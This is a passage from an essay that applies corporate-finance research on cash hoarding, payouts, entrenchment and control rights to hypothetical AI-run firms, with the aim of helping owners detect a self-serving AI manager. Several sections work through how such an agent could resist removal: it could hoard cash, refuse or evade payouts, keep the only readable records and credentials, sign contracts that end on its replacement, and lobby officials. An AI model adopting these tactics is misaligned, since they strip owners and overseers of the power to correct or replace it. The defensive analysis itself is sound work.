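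Raising money later can be expensive. Halford, McConnell and colleagues (2014), in *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash*, cite average costs of 6 to 8% of the sum raised when a listed company sells new shares, including the fall in its share price. The cost of raising money is about 1.5% for borrowing and around 25% when a private company first sells shares to the public.

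At a cost of 8%, a firm has to sell $108.7 million of shares to end up with $100 million, so it loses $8.7 million. Keeping the original $100 million for a year costs the owners $4 million. If the firm can get its money back out of the 6% investment when it needs it, keeping the cash is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is above 4/8.7, or 46%. The answer is very different for other firms:

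| Firm's alternative to keeping $100 million | Cost if it turns out to need the money | Chance of need that justifies keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow at a cost of 1.5% | $1.5 million | None is high enough |
| Sell shares at a cost of 8% | $8.7 million | 46% |
| Sell shares to the public for the first time, at a cost of 25% | $33.3 million | 12% |
| No outside money, and a $50 million loss if it runs short | $50 million | 8% |

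A faithful manager in the last row would keep a large reserve against a fairly unlikely disaster. From outside, this precaution looks just like hoarding. It is also hard to know whether the disaster would hurt the shareholders or only the manager.

A company may also have good reason to keep cash for future projects, such as a factory it expects to build in two years. Investors may be unable to judge the plan without information that would also help the company's competitors.

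A firm's stage of life affects all of these reasons. Young firms tend to have more good projects than their earnings can fund, so they keep everything and raise more. Mature firms earn more than they can usefully invest, so they distribute the excess. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz tested this life-cycle theory by comparing how much of a firm's equity came from past profits with how much shareholders had put in. Firms usually paid dividends if their equity came mostly from past profits, but almost none did if it came mostly from shareholders' contributions.

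The theory explains part of a large change in American payouts. Fama and French (2001) report in *Disappearing dividends* that the proportion of listed firms paying cash dividends fell from 66.5% in 1978 to 20.8% in 1999. One cause was that more of the listed firms were small and growing, with low profits, and such firms had never paid dividends. But firms of every kind had also become less likely to pay. An investor who judged firms in 1999 by the payout habits of 1978 would have suspected far too many managers.

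*Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025) emphasizes that firms in the distribution phase of their lives dominate the public stock markets, measured by value or earnings. A large, profitable firm that pays out little is therefore unusual, and investors may reasonably ask why. The big technology companies whose payouts fell so low in 2026 could explain that they were spending the money on data centres rather than holding it as cash.

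Many of the first AI-run firms will presumably be young. If so, most will pay their owners nothing for years, and the owners will want it that way. Low payouts will be a weak warning sign until such a firm has steady profits and has run out of obviously good uses for them.

### Eleven firms that won lawsuits

Hoarding cash is hard to distinguish from keeping it for good reasons, because firms with plenty of cash often have plenty of opportunities too. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, avoided this problem by studying firms that received money for reasons unrelated to their prospects. They started with 110 American companies that had won or lost lawsuits in the 1980s. They dropped awards that were small relative to the firm's income and cases that might have affected its current business, such as disputes about products it still made.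 This left eleven winners, several of which had won lawsuits about products they had already stopped making.

The median award was $8.9 million after tax and legal fees, and the median firm's award was worth 22% of its assets. Most of the firms had little reason to invest the money. Investors valued each dollar of the median firm's book assets at only 52 cents, which suggests they expected little from further spending on the same business. A manager who cared only about shareholders would probably have paid out most of the money to them.

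| What the firms did | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Raised dividends | 0% |
| Bought back more shares than before | 15% |
| Invested more in plant and equipment | 6% |
| Bought other businesses | 101% |
| Increased long-term debt | 15% |
| Paid the top three executives more in cash | 16% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because each is a separate median and the firms had other money too. In general, firms with poor prospects received a large sum, spent about as much on acquisitions, and borrowed more. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business. It sold two of its three new businesses within two years.

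Even when the firms bought back shares, they mostly bought from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the management, rather than offering to buy from everyone. Berkey Photo paid above the market price for the 16% stake of its largest shareholder, which had been planning to increase that stake to 45%. At Howell, the chief executive's holding rose from 30% to 53% while the firm bought out some of his relatives. Jensen noted that share prices usually rise when a firm buys back its shares but fall when it buys out a particular shareholder, apparently because a takeover becomes less likely. An investor who counted every buyback as a sign of good behaviour would have misjudged these managers, who were protecting themselves.

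Some of the money went to good use. Their awards let several firms close loss-making operations that they could not afford to close before. Cleaning up UNC Resources' mines and uranium plants cost more than half of its award. Jamesbury built a plant for new products, and it was the only firm whose market value rose by more than its award when the news came out.

Overall, though, the firms seem to have spent the money poorly. Blanchard and colleagues calculated that after three years the median firm was worth $31 million less than if it had earned 10% on the money it invested, in something its managers' ambitions could not affect. This figure is less certain than the record of what the firms bought. By another of their three measures, the median loss was close to zero, because that measure used a different assumption about how much a firm must invest to keep its value.

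Most surprisingly, the three firms out of eleven that made no significant acquisitions all merged with other firms within three years. Blanchard and colleagues suggested that cash attracts buyers, so a manager who wants to stay independent has a reason to convert it into assets that are harder to seize. They acknowledged that eleven firms are far too few to prove this.

The economists concluded that the managers wanted their firms to survive, with themselves in charge. Of the behaviour in the table, only the higher pay depends on a specifically human motive. An AI manager that valued future control at 500 would have a reason to do everything else: keep the money from the owners, buy businesses that are hard to sell, and get rid of shareholders who might remove it. Windfalls were useful to the economists because they bring in cash without new opportunities, and a windfall in an AI-run firm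 would be worth watching closely for the same reason.

### What investors will pay for a dollar inside the firm

If investors expect managers to waste cash, an extra dollar of cash should add less than a dollar to a firm's value. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007), in *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings*, estimated that investors valued a dollar of cash in a poorly governed firm at only $0.42 to $0.88, and that good governance about doubled this value.

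Their sample covered 1,958 listed American firms from 1990 to 2003. They measured governance mainly by how many takeover defences a firm had and how much of it belonged to institutions with stakes above 5%. The lower figure came from the firms with the most defences, and the higher one from the firms with the fewest large shareholders.

The estimates look implausibly high. Halford and colleagues pointed out that a dollar held by a firm should not be worth much more than it would cost the firm to raise a dollar from investors, which is about $1.09 for a typical listed company. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's figures for well-governed firms were $1.27 and $1.62. The larger figure implies that an ordinary, well-run company loses 38% of whatever it raises, more than the 25% lost in a first sale of shares to the public.

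When Halford and colleagues repeated the analysis, they estimated that a dollar of cash was worth $0.88 in firms with many takeover defences and $1.23 in firms with few, a gap of 35 cents compared with $1.20 in the original. They could get near the original gap only by leaving extreme values in the data untouched. The value of a dollar should also be about the same whether a firm has just gained it or just spent it, but the method gave $1.07 for firms whose cash was rising and $0.15 for firms whose cash was falling.

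Tax complicates the lower figures as well. If shareholders will pay 15% tax on a payout, a dollar that a perfectly faithful manager is about to distribute is worth only 85 cents to them. A value of $0.88 is therefore weak evidence of waste. Investors plausibly still discount cash held by managers they cannot easily replace, but estimates of the discount's size are unreliable.

Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's evidence on what happened to the cash does not depend on the disputed method. They estimated how much cash each firm would normally hold, given its characteristics, and followed the firms that held more. The median firm used up almost 30% of the excess within five years. Firms with many takeover defences used up more than half, while firms with few defences kept theirs. Among firms that used up their excess cash, the poorly governed ones later earned lower returns on their assets, but the well-governed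 ones did not.

A large cash balance is an unreliable sign of bad management, because the worst managers may already have spent the money and the firms that still have it may be the careful ones. The normal level of cash also changes over time. The median listed American firm held 5.4% of its assets in cash in 1990 and over 12% in 2003.

An AI manager might be more patient than the managers in this sample and hold cash for longer, or it might spend the cash on computing power immediately. Investors should therefore check how much cash the firm has generated but not paid out over several years, as well as its current balance. Suppose a firm generates $100 million of free cash a year for five years, pays out none of it, and spends $450 million on acquisitions and data centres. Investors who looked only at the balance would see an increase of $50 million, although the manager had withheld $500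 million from the owners.

### How much high retention reveals

The earlier example assumed that 60% of firms that were not serving their owners held excess cash, compared with 30% of other firms. On those figures, excess cash raised the probability that a firm was not serving its owners from 10% to 18%. The 30% may be too low, since firms have many honest reasons to keep cash. If it is 40%, excess cash raises the probability only to 14%, and an investor who sold every firm that held it would be wrong about six times out of seven.

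High retention is a more useful sign once the investor has ruled out some of the honest reasons for it. Among mature firms with steady profits, weak projects and easy access to loans, perhaps 15% of faithful managers would still retain a lot, compared with the same 60% of the others. High retention then raises the probability that a manager is not faithful from 10% to 31%. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on the exact values. High retention is stronger evidence the more rarely a faithful manager in the same position would keep the money.

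High cash retention by itself is a weak warning sign, useful mainly for deciding which firms to examine more closely. It is a moderately strong sign when it persists in a firm with plenty of cash and few good projects, and a stronger one if retention also does not fall as the projects get worse.

### How much refusing a request reveals

A direct request for a payout removes some of the uncertainty, because the manager can no longer assume that the owners are content for it to keep the money. But shareholders in a listed company usually cannot order a dividend. The board makes that decision, so a request may come from the board or from one large shareholder with his own plans. In the 1990s the investor Kirk Kerkorian pressed Chrysler to pay out part of its almost $8 billion in cash, and eventually tried to take control of the company. Carmakers can lose money quickly in a recession, so even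 a faithful manager might have resisted him.

An AI manager can object to a payout without refusing it. A faithful manager that knows about a promising project ought to tell the owners before they withdraw the money, and give reasons they can check. If they still want the cash after hearing those reasons, it should pay. Refusing at that point is hard to explain as concern for the owners, unless the payout would be illegal, break a loan agreement or endanger the firm.

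How much owners can learn from a refusal or a payment depends on how easily they can remove the manager. Suppose again that one AI manager in ten has a goal that conflicts with the owners', and that 3% of faithful managers refuse a request from owners who have heard their reasons. Only 10% of the managers with conflicting goals might risk refusing if removal is easy, compared with 80% if it is difficult.

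| What the owners see | Faithful managers who do this | Managers with a conflicting goal who do this | Probability of a conflicting goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, when removal is easy | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| Refusal, when removal is difficult | 3% | 80% | 75% |
| Payment, when removal is easy | 97% | 90% | 9% |
| Payment, when removal is difficult | 97% | 20% | 2% |

A refusal to pay is much stronger evidence than high retention in both cases. It is weaker evidence of a conflicting goal when the manager is easy to remove, because a manager hiding such a goal would normally pay. For the same reason, the owners learn almost nothing from a payment under those conditions. They learn the most when the manager thinks it could safely refuse, but that is also when they are least likely to be paid.

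A clever agent might avoid having to refuse a payout by spending the cash before anyone asked for it, or by taking out a loan that forbids dividends and then citing the terms. Blanchard and colleagues considered whether loan agreements had prevented the lawsuit winners from paying dividends and found no sign that they had. Owners who hear this excuse from an AI manager should check when it agreed to the restriction and whether the firm needed the loan. If the firm had plenty of cash at the time, the restriction is itself a form of payout resistance.

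### One payout or a promise of many

A single payment to shareholders leaves the manager in control of next year's cash. Jensen thought even a supposedly permanent dividend increase was a weak promise, because managers can cut it later. Debt is a stronger promise, because if a firm borrows to pay its shareholders and then fails to pay the interest, its lenders can take it to bankruptcy court.

An agent that pays out on request may therefore resist a binding commitment. The vaccine agent valued future control at 500 and gave up the $100 million when refusal carried more than a 14% risk of removal. If the owners also ask it to take on debt that will absorb most of the firm's future free cash, agreeing would leave it so little money to direct that future control would be worth only 100 to it. Agreeing is then worth 22 + 100 = 122, and refusing is still worth (1 − q) × 606. The agent agrees only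 if q, the risk of removal, is above 80%.

This makes resistance to committing to future payouts a useful warning sign in an agent that has always paid out. It is not conclusive, because a faithful manager may also oppose heavy borrowing. As Stulz points out, more debt makes financial distress more likely, and a young firm with uncertain income should avoid it. Resistance is most suspicious when the manager of a mature firm with steady profits agrees to every individual payout but finds a new objection to every arrangement that would make payouts automatic.

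The agent can also try to reduce the risk of removal. If refusing a request for $100 million carries a 20% risk, the vaccine agent pays out and gets 522. If it could first reduce the risk to 5%, refusing would be worth 0.95 × 606, or about 576. The protection would be worth about 54 to the agent on this request, and the agent would still have it the next time the owners asked for money.

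## Why might such an agent seek control rather than size?

The vaccine agent would pay for protection against removal, even though this adds nothing to the firm's sales, assets or headcount. An investor who watched only for growth could miss it.

Suppose an AI system could run either of two parcel companies. The larger one has sales of $2 billion and 9,000 employees, but its lenders forbid it to sell depots, a union agreement fixes its routes, and the board must approve every payment above $1 million. The smaller one has sales of $300 million, and its manager can spend $40 million a year without asking anyone. A manager who enjoys running a big company would choose the larger one, but an agent that wants a malaria vaccine would probably choose the smaller one because it could send some of the $40 million to a laboratory. In Tarsney's terms, assets that an agent cannot redirect add little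 to the set of lotteries it can choose from.

### The right to decide

Control rights are rights to decide how assets are used, and cash-flow rights are rights to the income they produce. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, explain that control rights are worth having because no contract can cover everything that might happen, so somebody must have the right to decide whatever it leaves open. They call this the residual right of control and define ownership as having it.

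Their example is a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer and later finds that it could sell more. If the contract does not mention extra copies, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print them, and can demand a larger share of the profit for doing so.

Residual rights suit an agent with a distant goal because it cannot know in advance everything it will need. A contract for 10,000 hours of computing time in March is useful only if the agent needs the time then, whereas control of the data centre lets it use the computers whenever it needs them.

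An AI manager can lose this kind of control. As Grossman and Hart describe it, the shareholders of a company hold control as a group and delegate it to the board, which in turn relies on a manager. Because the board can take control back, a manager who wants to keep it has a reason to make that difficult.

### Making the manager expensive to replace

Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, model a manager who invests the firm's money in assets that are worth more under him than under anyone else. They ask how he should position himself to pursue whatever he wants, whether that is wealth, fame or luxuries, so their argument does not depend on his being human.

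One of their examples is a railway with a lot of free cash flow, which its chief executive can spend on upgrading the railway or raising the dividend. If he is the best available person to run a railway, the upgrade makes the shareholders more dependent on him, so he has a reason to choose it even when the dividend would be worth more to them.

In the model, the manager invests an amount I, which costs p per unit. B(I) is the present value of the resulting profits for each unit of managerial ability. It rises with I, but each addition helps less than the last. If the incumbent's ability is a and the best replacement's is r, then the firm is worth:

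- under the incumbent, a × B(I) − p × I
- under a replacement, r × B(I + J) − p × (I + J)

Here J is any extra amount that the replacement invests. It cannot be negative, because nobody can recover money already invested. The model also assumes that a is greater than r. A less able manager would have wanted to invest less, so J is zero.

The manager negotiates his pay after he has spent the money, so the board can ignore the cost and compare a × B(I) with r × B(I). The more the first exceeds the second, the more pay he can demand, though he never captures the whole difference. If he is worse than the replacement by more than the board will tolerate, the board fires him.

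The owners would like investment to stop where a × B′(I) = p, meaning that one more unit would bring in just what it costs. A manager who owns a fraction θ of the shares stops where

θ[a × B′(I) − p] + (1 − θ) × f′ × (a − r) × B′(I) = 0.

Here f′ is how much his pay rises when the gap widens by a dollar. The first term is the effect on the value of his shares, and the second is the effect on his pay. At the owners' preferred level, the first term is zero, but the second is still positive because more investment would widen the gap. So he keeps investing until the loss on his shares cancels the gain in pay.

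As an invented example, let B(I) be 20√I million dollars, let each unit of investment cost $1 million, and let a = 1 and r = 0.8.

| Investment ($ million) | Profits under the incumbent | Profits under a replacement | Owners' loss from replacing the incumbent | Value of the firm after the cost of investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 100 |
| 190 | 276 | 221 | 55 | 86 |
| 400 | 400 | 320 | 80 | 0 |

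Shleifer and Vishny point out that managers can do enormous damage in pursuit of quite small rewards. As an example, if the owners want $100 million of investment, a manager who owns 5% of the shares and whose pay is a tenth of the gap chooses about $190 million. His pay goes up by $1.5 million, he loses about $0.8 million on his shares, and the firm loses $14 million of its value.

### From pay to freedom of action

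Shleifer and Vishny include in a manager's reward not only salary but also pet projects that the board knows are wasteful and more say over the firm's strategy. Their reasoning can be applied to an AI manager by leaving out the salary. With $100 million invested, the owners would lose $40 million by replacing the vaccine agent. Even without a threat from the agent, they would therefore do better to keep it if they discovered that it was diverting $39 million to malaria research. With $190 million invested, they would tolerate a diversion of nearly $55 million.

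| Step in the model | Does it hold for an AI manager? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the investment | Yes, since this depends on the asset |
| The board approves it before understanding the consequences | Yes, and perhaps more often, if the system knows far more than the board |
| A wider gap brings a reward | Yes, if freedom of action helps with the agent's goal |
| The incumbent runs the asset better than any replacement | Uncertain, since a newer system may be better |
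| The manager's own shares limit the overinvestment | No, though concern for the owners' wealth would have the same effect |

The problem is worse in the last row, where the agent owns no shares and does not care about the owners' wealth. There θ is zero, so only the second term of the equation remains. That term is positive at every level of investment, so the agent always wants to invest more. At $400 million, the investment has left the owners with nothing, while the agent has $80 million worth of freedom. Only outside limits would stop it, such as a cap on investment, a shortage of cash, or a board that dismissed it when the firm's value fell too far.

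General intelligence may give an AI manager little protection against being replaced. Developers often release better systems, and the owners might even be able to run a second copy of the same system with different instructions. That copy would be just as able as the first.

To avoid being replaced, an AI manager would need an advantage that a replacement could not copy. Shleifer and Vishny describe a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can figure out. An AI manager could similarly organize customer records, forecasts and notes on supplier agreements in a way that only it understood. This would cost almost nothing, and investors would not see it in the accounts.

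Shleifer and Vishny suggest that boards could reduce entrenchment by promising generous severance pay. Such pay would not tempt an AI manager that had no use for money after its dismissal.

### When a smaller firm is safer for its manager

The model predicts growth only in areas where the incumbent is strong. Shleifer and Vishny note that the firm may be too small in areas where he is weak, because a rival could outperform him there.

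An AI manager might run parcel delivery better than any replacement would, by $20 million a year, but run warehouses worse, by $15 million a year. Replacing it would then cost the owners only $5 million a year. If it sold the warehouses, replacing it would cost them $20 million a year, so shrinking the firm would make the manager safer from replacement. The sale might even please the owners, since a buyer who can run the warehouses better should be willing to pay a good price. Shleifer and Vishny expect such sales to raise the seller's share price nearly every time.

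Headcount is an especially poor guide to control. Hiring people does not entrench a manager, because a replacement can easily dismiss those employees. A specialized plant that the firm could sell only at a large loss entrenches the manager much more. By the same reasoning, renting computing power by the hour does little to protect an AI manager from being replaced, and a data centre designed around the AI's own software does more.

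Relationships can entrench a manager without any investment in equipment. Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left the company. Shleifer and Vishny argue that managers therefore prefer unwritten understandings, which depend on their own reputations, to written contracts, which would still hold after they left. An AI manager would gain the same advantage from an unwritten promise to treat a supplier fairly in a future shortage, if the supplier trusted that system but not its successor.

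The evidence for the model is mostly indirect. Shleifer and Vishny cite managers who resist takeovers and make acquisitions that lower their own firms' value, but managers might also overinvest in a business, such as railways, simply because they like it. They admit that this simpler explanation would be extremely difficult to rule out. They also think that most investments in what a manager does well are good for shareholders, even though such investments make the manager harder to replace. An AI manager's expansion of the business it is best at is therefore not in itself a reason for investors to be alarmed.

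### Controlling more than one owns

A manager can also gain control of assets whose income goes mostly to other people. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) describes three ways to do this.

Dual-class shares carry different numbers of votes. Sweden's Wallenberg family controlled the appliance maker Electrolux through a holding company that had about 95% of the votes but less than 7% of the equity.

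A pyramid is a chain of companies, each with a controlling stake in the next. If a family owns 50% of the first company, which owns 50% of the second, which owns 50% of the third, then the family controls the third company but is entitled to only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of its cash flow. If the third company is worth $800 million and the other two own nothing else, the family needs $100 million of its own money to control it.

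Cross-holdings are stakes that companies own in each other. Suppose two companies each own 40% of the other, and a controller buys 11% of each. The controller then has 51% of the votes in both, because it directs the 40% stakes as well as its own 11%. Only 60% of each company's shares are held outside the pair, so the controller's share of the cash flow is 11/60, or about 18%.

Controllers with small stakes have strong reasons to keep a firm large. Let α be the controller's share of the cash flow, V the total value of an asset, and B the part of that value that only the controller enjoys. If the firm would distribute the proceeds of a sale, the controller agrees to sell only at a price above

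V + ((1 − α) / α) × B.

If the private benefits of control are 5% of an asset's value, a controller with half of the cash-flow rights will sell the asset only for at least 5% more than it is worth. The minimum premium rises to 35% for a controller who holds 12.5% of the cash-flow rights through a pyramid, and to 45% for one who holds 10%. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expect such controllers to retain cash, resist payouts and build conglomerates, unless the law or the need to protect their reputation restrains them.

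An AI manager with no shares is at the far end of this scale. As α approaches zero, the price it would want rises without limit, unless it cares about the owners' wealth or expects them to spend the proceeds on its goal. If the money stayed in the firm, it might gladly sell.

An AI system that runs a company also does not need shares of its own to build a pyramid, because it can vote the company's shares in a second firm. With $100 million of the company's retained cash, it could buy all of a business worth $100 million or half of one worth $200 million. The second purchase puts twice as much under its direction for the same money. Similarly, a family that uses one firm to set up another can draw on all of the first firm's retained earnings, including the part that belongs to other shareholders. In *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups*, Almeida and Wolfenzon argue that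 this access to cash is part of why pyramids exist. If they are right, retained cash and control go together, and an investor who finds a lot of one should look for the other.

AI systems might also acquire votes through fiduciary voting, in which someone votes shares on behalf of other people. *One Share-One Vote* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) lists this among the mechanisms that can separate votes from cash-flow rights. An AI system that voted a pension fund's shares would have influence over hundreds of companies without any claim on their income.

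A large gap between control and cash-flow rights does not prove that the controller is self-serving. Anthropic, a human-run AI developer, plans an extreme gap of this kind for its stock-market listing. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that one class of stock lets an independent trust elect a majority of the board, and another gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Neither class carries economic rights. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder will also own about 3.2% of the ordinary shares, with 1.6% of the total votes, so together the founders will have about 61% of the votes on those matters and 22% of the ordinary shares.

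The stated purpose of founder control at Anthropic is to protect the company's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. The company's filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, warns that its decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left and their special stock is gone, the board will switch to staggered three-year terms, a familiar takeover defence. Investors can measure these arrangements precisely, but they have to judge the motive separately. The arrangements do show how little ordinary shareholders could do if they disagreed with the people in charge.

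### Controlling what the firm depends on

Control can come from dependence as well as from votes. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) developed resource dependence theory, which holds that organizations try to control the things they depend on. The theory borrows its account of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson, in which A has power over B if A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. Two organizations can have power over each other. For example, General Motors needed car bodies that only Fisher Body could supply in volume, and Fisher Body had no other customer of that size.

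The theory suits an agent that does not care about wealth. According to Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, it attributes three motives to the people who run organizations: survival, autonomy and stable relations with trading partners. They list a firm's tactics from least to most restrictive: finding a second supplier, joining a trade association, forming a joint venture, offering a powerful supplier a seat on its board, and buying the supplier outright. On this view, a firm buys suppliers to control what it needs, buys competitors to strengthen its bargaining position, and enters new industries to depend less on any one partner, though such purchases may do little for shareholders.

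The theory has reasonable support but some serious weaknesses. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) examined every study that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book in 29 leading journals over 33 years. Most mentioned the book only in passing, but its predictions about mergers, alliances, shared directors and changes of chief executive had largely held up.

Davis and Cobb are more critical of the original evidence, which compared whole industries instead of firms. For example, Pfeffer and Salancik reported patterns in how often competitors shared directors, although American law had forbidden this since 1914. These patterns probably appeared because the data put firms as different as DuPont and Avon in the same industry. So the theory is a good guide to where a firm may want control, but an investor cannot use it to show that any particular merger was about power.

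Recent deals over computing power show how a firm can gain influence over another without voting rights. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Amazon and Google reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic. But the agreements gave the cloud companies various rights to be consulted, to receive exclusive or preferential treatment, and to see sensitive technical and financial information. In at least one case, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud.

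The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' computers. Contracts and technical obstacles could make switching costly. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) describes a deal that continued this pattern, in which Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic has since signed large agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX. Having several suppliers is the least restrictive tactic on Davis and Cobb's list.

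An AI manager has to consider the firm's dependence on outsiders and its own dependence on the owners, and the same contract can affect both.

| Resource | What a faithful manager might do | What an entrenching manager might do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Sign contracts with two suppliers and standard equipment | Sign one long contract for equipment that suits only its own software |
| Data | Keep records that any competent system can read | Keep the only usable version of the customer records |
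| Credentials | Make sure that several people can approve payments and change the software | Become the only holder of the necessary keys |
| Key suppliers | Agree on terms that bind the firm, whoever manages it | Agree on terms that end if the firm replaces the AI system |
| Political influence | Explain the firm's position to regulators | Persuade officials that replacing the system would endanger jobs or services |

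Data can matter more than anything on the balance sheet. Grossman and Hart point out that an independent insurance agent owns the list of clients, while the insurer owns the list that its employees use. An independent agent and an employee who sell the same policies to the same number of people are therefore in very different positions if they quarrel with the insurer.

Credentials are passwords or digital keys that let their holder act for the firm. The owners may be legally entitled to move the firm's money, but they cannot do so promptly if only the AI system has the credentials for the account. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) argues that access to critical resources can give people power without ownership, and sometimes works better than ownership. Access may be the only kind of power available to an AI system that legally owns nothing.

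Political influence can protect a manager directly. Davis and Cobb describe a large Michigan property firm that faced an unwanted takeover bid from another state. The firm persuaded Michigan's legislature to pass a law blocking the bid, supposedly to save local jobs, which included those of the firm's own managers. Such a law would be just as useful to an AI manager.

### The advantages of size

One objection is that size itself gives a firm power. Big firms buy more cheaply, spread fixed costs over more sales and can afford better lawyers. Davis and Cobb list growing large as a tactic in its own right, particularly for a bank that becomes too big for the government to let fail.

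Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, argues that firms can use money to get political power and then use that power to make more money. He calls this the Medici vicious circle, after the family that ruled Florence. In 1600 the East India Company received a 15-year monopoly on British trade with India. It kept at least part of that monopoly for 233 years through loans to the Treasury, lobbying and bribes. A powerful firm may not even have to spend money, because officials who hope for a job later will take its wishes seriously if they expect it to be around to hire them.

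Size also strengthens entrenchment in Shleifer and Vishny's model. If a replacement's decisions would earn 2% less than the current manager's, replacing him would lose the owners $2 million in a firm with $100 million of profits, and $20 million in one with $1 billion. The larger firm's owners would put up with much more before replacing him.

So the objection is partly right, and an AI manager might expand to gain control. But most of these advantages depend on having something other people cannot get elsewhere, and sales are a poor measure of this. A parcel company with $5 billion of sales and twenty strong rivals has little power over its customers, while a company with $50 million of sales may have a lot if it owns the only refrigerated warehouse at an airport that handles vaccines. Zingales's argument is mainly about market power, which large firms often, but not always, have.

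Size has drawbacks for an agent too. Zingales notes that firms with more market power have more reason to fear that politicians will take their profits. A big firm also attracts attention from competition authorities and journalists. An agent that valued size only for the control it brought would weigh these drawbacks and give up size that brought no control. It might sell a division with 3,000 employees to pay for a veto over its main supplier, which a manager who loved running a big company would find much harder to do.

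### What outsiders could measure

An investor can calculate the gap between control and cash-flow rights in a group of companies by multiplying the ownership stakes down the chain and comparing the result with the controller's share of the votes, but the information is hard to get. Bebchuk and Kastiel's *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* discusses disclosures that would show investors how far a controller can reduce its stake without losing control.

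In a firm whose AI manager owns no shares, the amount of money the manager can commit without anyone's approval is a more useful measure than the firm's size. If that amount rises from $40 million to $120 million a year while sales stay flat, the manager has gained a lot of control even though the firm looks no bigger. The owners may have had good reasons to allow the increase, but they should at least know that they approved it.

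The cost of replacing the system is harder to estimate, though a board could ask a competing supplier for a quote each year. Suppose replacement would cost $60 million, of which $20 million is profit the firm would lose because the current system makes better decisions. Owners should be glad of that part. The other $40 million might consist of cancellation fees, months of disruption and the work of converting records that no other system can read. If this second part grows every year while the business stays much the same, the system may be entrenching itself.

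Exclusive contracts deserve attention when they are long, when they cover something the firm cannot easily buy elsewhere, and especially when they mention the manager. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of loans that fall due if the management changes. A supply contract that ends when the firm replaces its AI system would have the same effect. The clause could be innocent, for example if the supplier relies on the system's forecasts, so the owners should ask which side wanted it.

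The premium a buyer pays for votes and vetoes is the price of control. In Bebchuk and colleagues' analysis, a controlling block of shares is worth α × S + B, where α is the block's fraction of the firm's cash flow, S is the value of that cash flow to all shareholders, and B is the value of control to the holder. If an AI manager pays $190 million for 30% of a supplier whose cash flow is worth $500 million, $150 million of that pays for the share of the cash flow and $40 million for control.

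The manager should be able to say what the owners get for the $40 million. Perhaps there was a 10% chance that the supplier would otherwise have cut the firm off, at a cost of $100 million. Preventing that would be worth about $10 million, which leaves $30 million to explain. The manager may have a good answer, such as a discount on future supplies. If its only answer is that control is always useful, the owners should ask whether the control is useful to them or just to the manager.

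## Do organizations accumulate when nobody can pocket the surplus?

Human managers usually have private reasons to hold on to money, so it is hard to know how much they would accumulate without those reasons. Nonprofits offer a partial test. They can make profits, but the law forbids them to distribute those profits to anyone who controls them. If they still build up far more money than they need, a mission may be enough to cause accumulation. The test is only partial because people run nonprofits, and those people care about pay, status and job security.

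Most nonprofits accumulate very little, probably because few have money to spare. *Starting from scratch* followed public charities over two decades and found that fewer than 2% built an endowment worth at least a year's expenses. According to *Do operating reserves stabilize spending by nonprofit organizations?*, a significant number have no reserves at all. The interesting cases are the organizations that have money to spare, as Jensen's oil companies did.

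### Why do universities have endowments?

An endowment is a fund that an organization invests, normally spending only part of the returns. In *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, the legal scholar Hansmann (1990) found it surprisingly hard to explain why rich American universities keep such large ones. Yale's was worth $2.1 billion in 1988. Yale also owned its buildings and collections outright, whereas large businesses borrow to pay for much of what they own. Hansmann's very rough guess was that the buildings and collections were worth about $2 billion, similar to the endowment.

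Universities accumulate endowments only partly because donors insist that their gifts be preserved. In 1985, 34% of the average university's endowment was money the university had chosen to save and was free to spend. Each dollar it saved meant less teaching or research that year, or higher fees. Yale's policy was to spend 4.5% of its endowment annually, its estimate of the long-run return after inflation. But it also kept adding new money, and its net withdrawals exceeded 4.5% in only one of the 66 years from 1920 to 1985.

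The usual defence of accumulating an endowment is fairness between generations. The economist James Tobin described university trustees as guardians of the future who give later spending the same weight as present spending. Hansmann objected that future students will probably be richer than today's, so saving for them transfers money from poorer students to richer ones.

A better defence of saving is that the money grows. Endowments had earned about 4% a year after inflation, while income per person had grown by about 2%. Whether waiting does more good depends on how much less a richer student gains from an extra dollar. If someone twice as rich gains half as much from it, a dollar saved for a year does 1.04 / 1.02 = 1.02 times as much good, so the university should wait. If they gain only a quarter as much, the saved dollar does 1.04 / 1.02² = 0.9996 times as much good, so the university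 should spend it now. Even a perfectly patient organization may therefore have no reason to accumulate. Hansmann added that training researchers and building libraries are also investments in the future, and that a university should save only if investing in stocks and bonds does more good.

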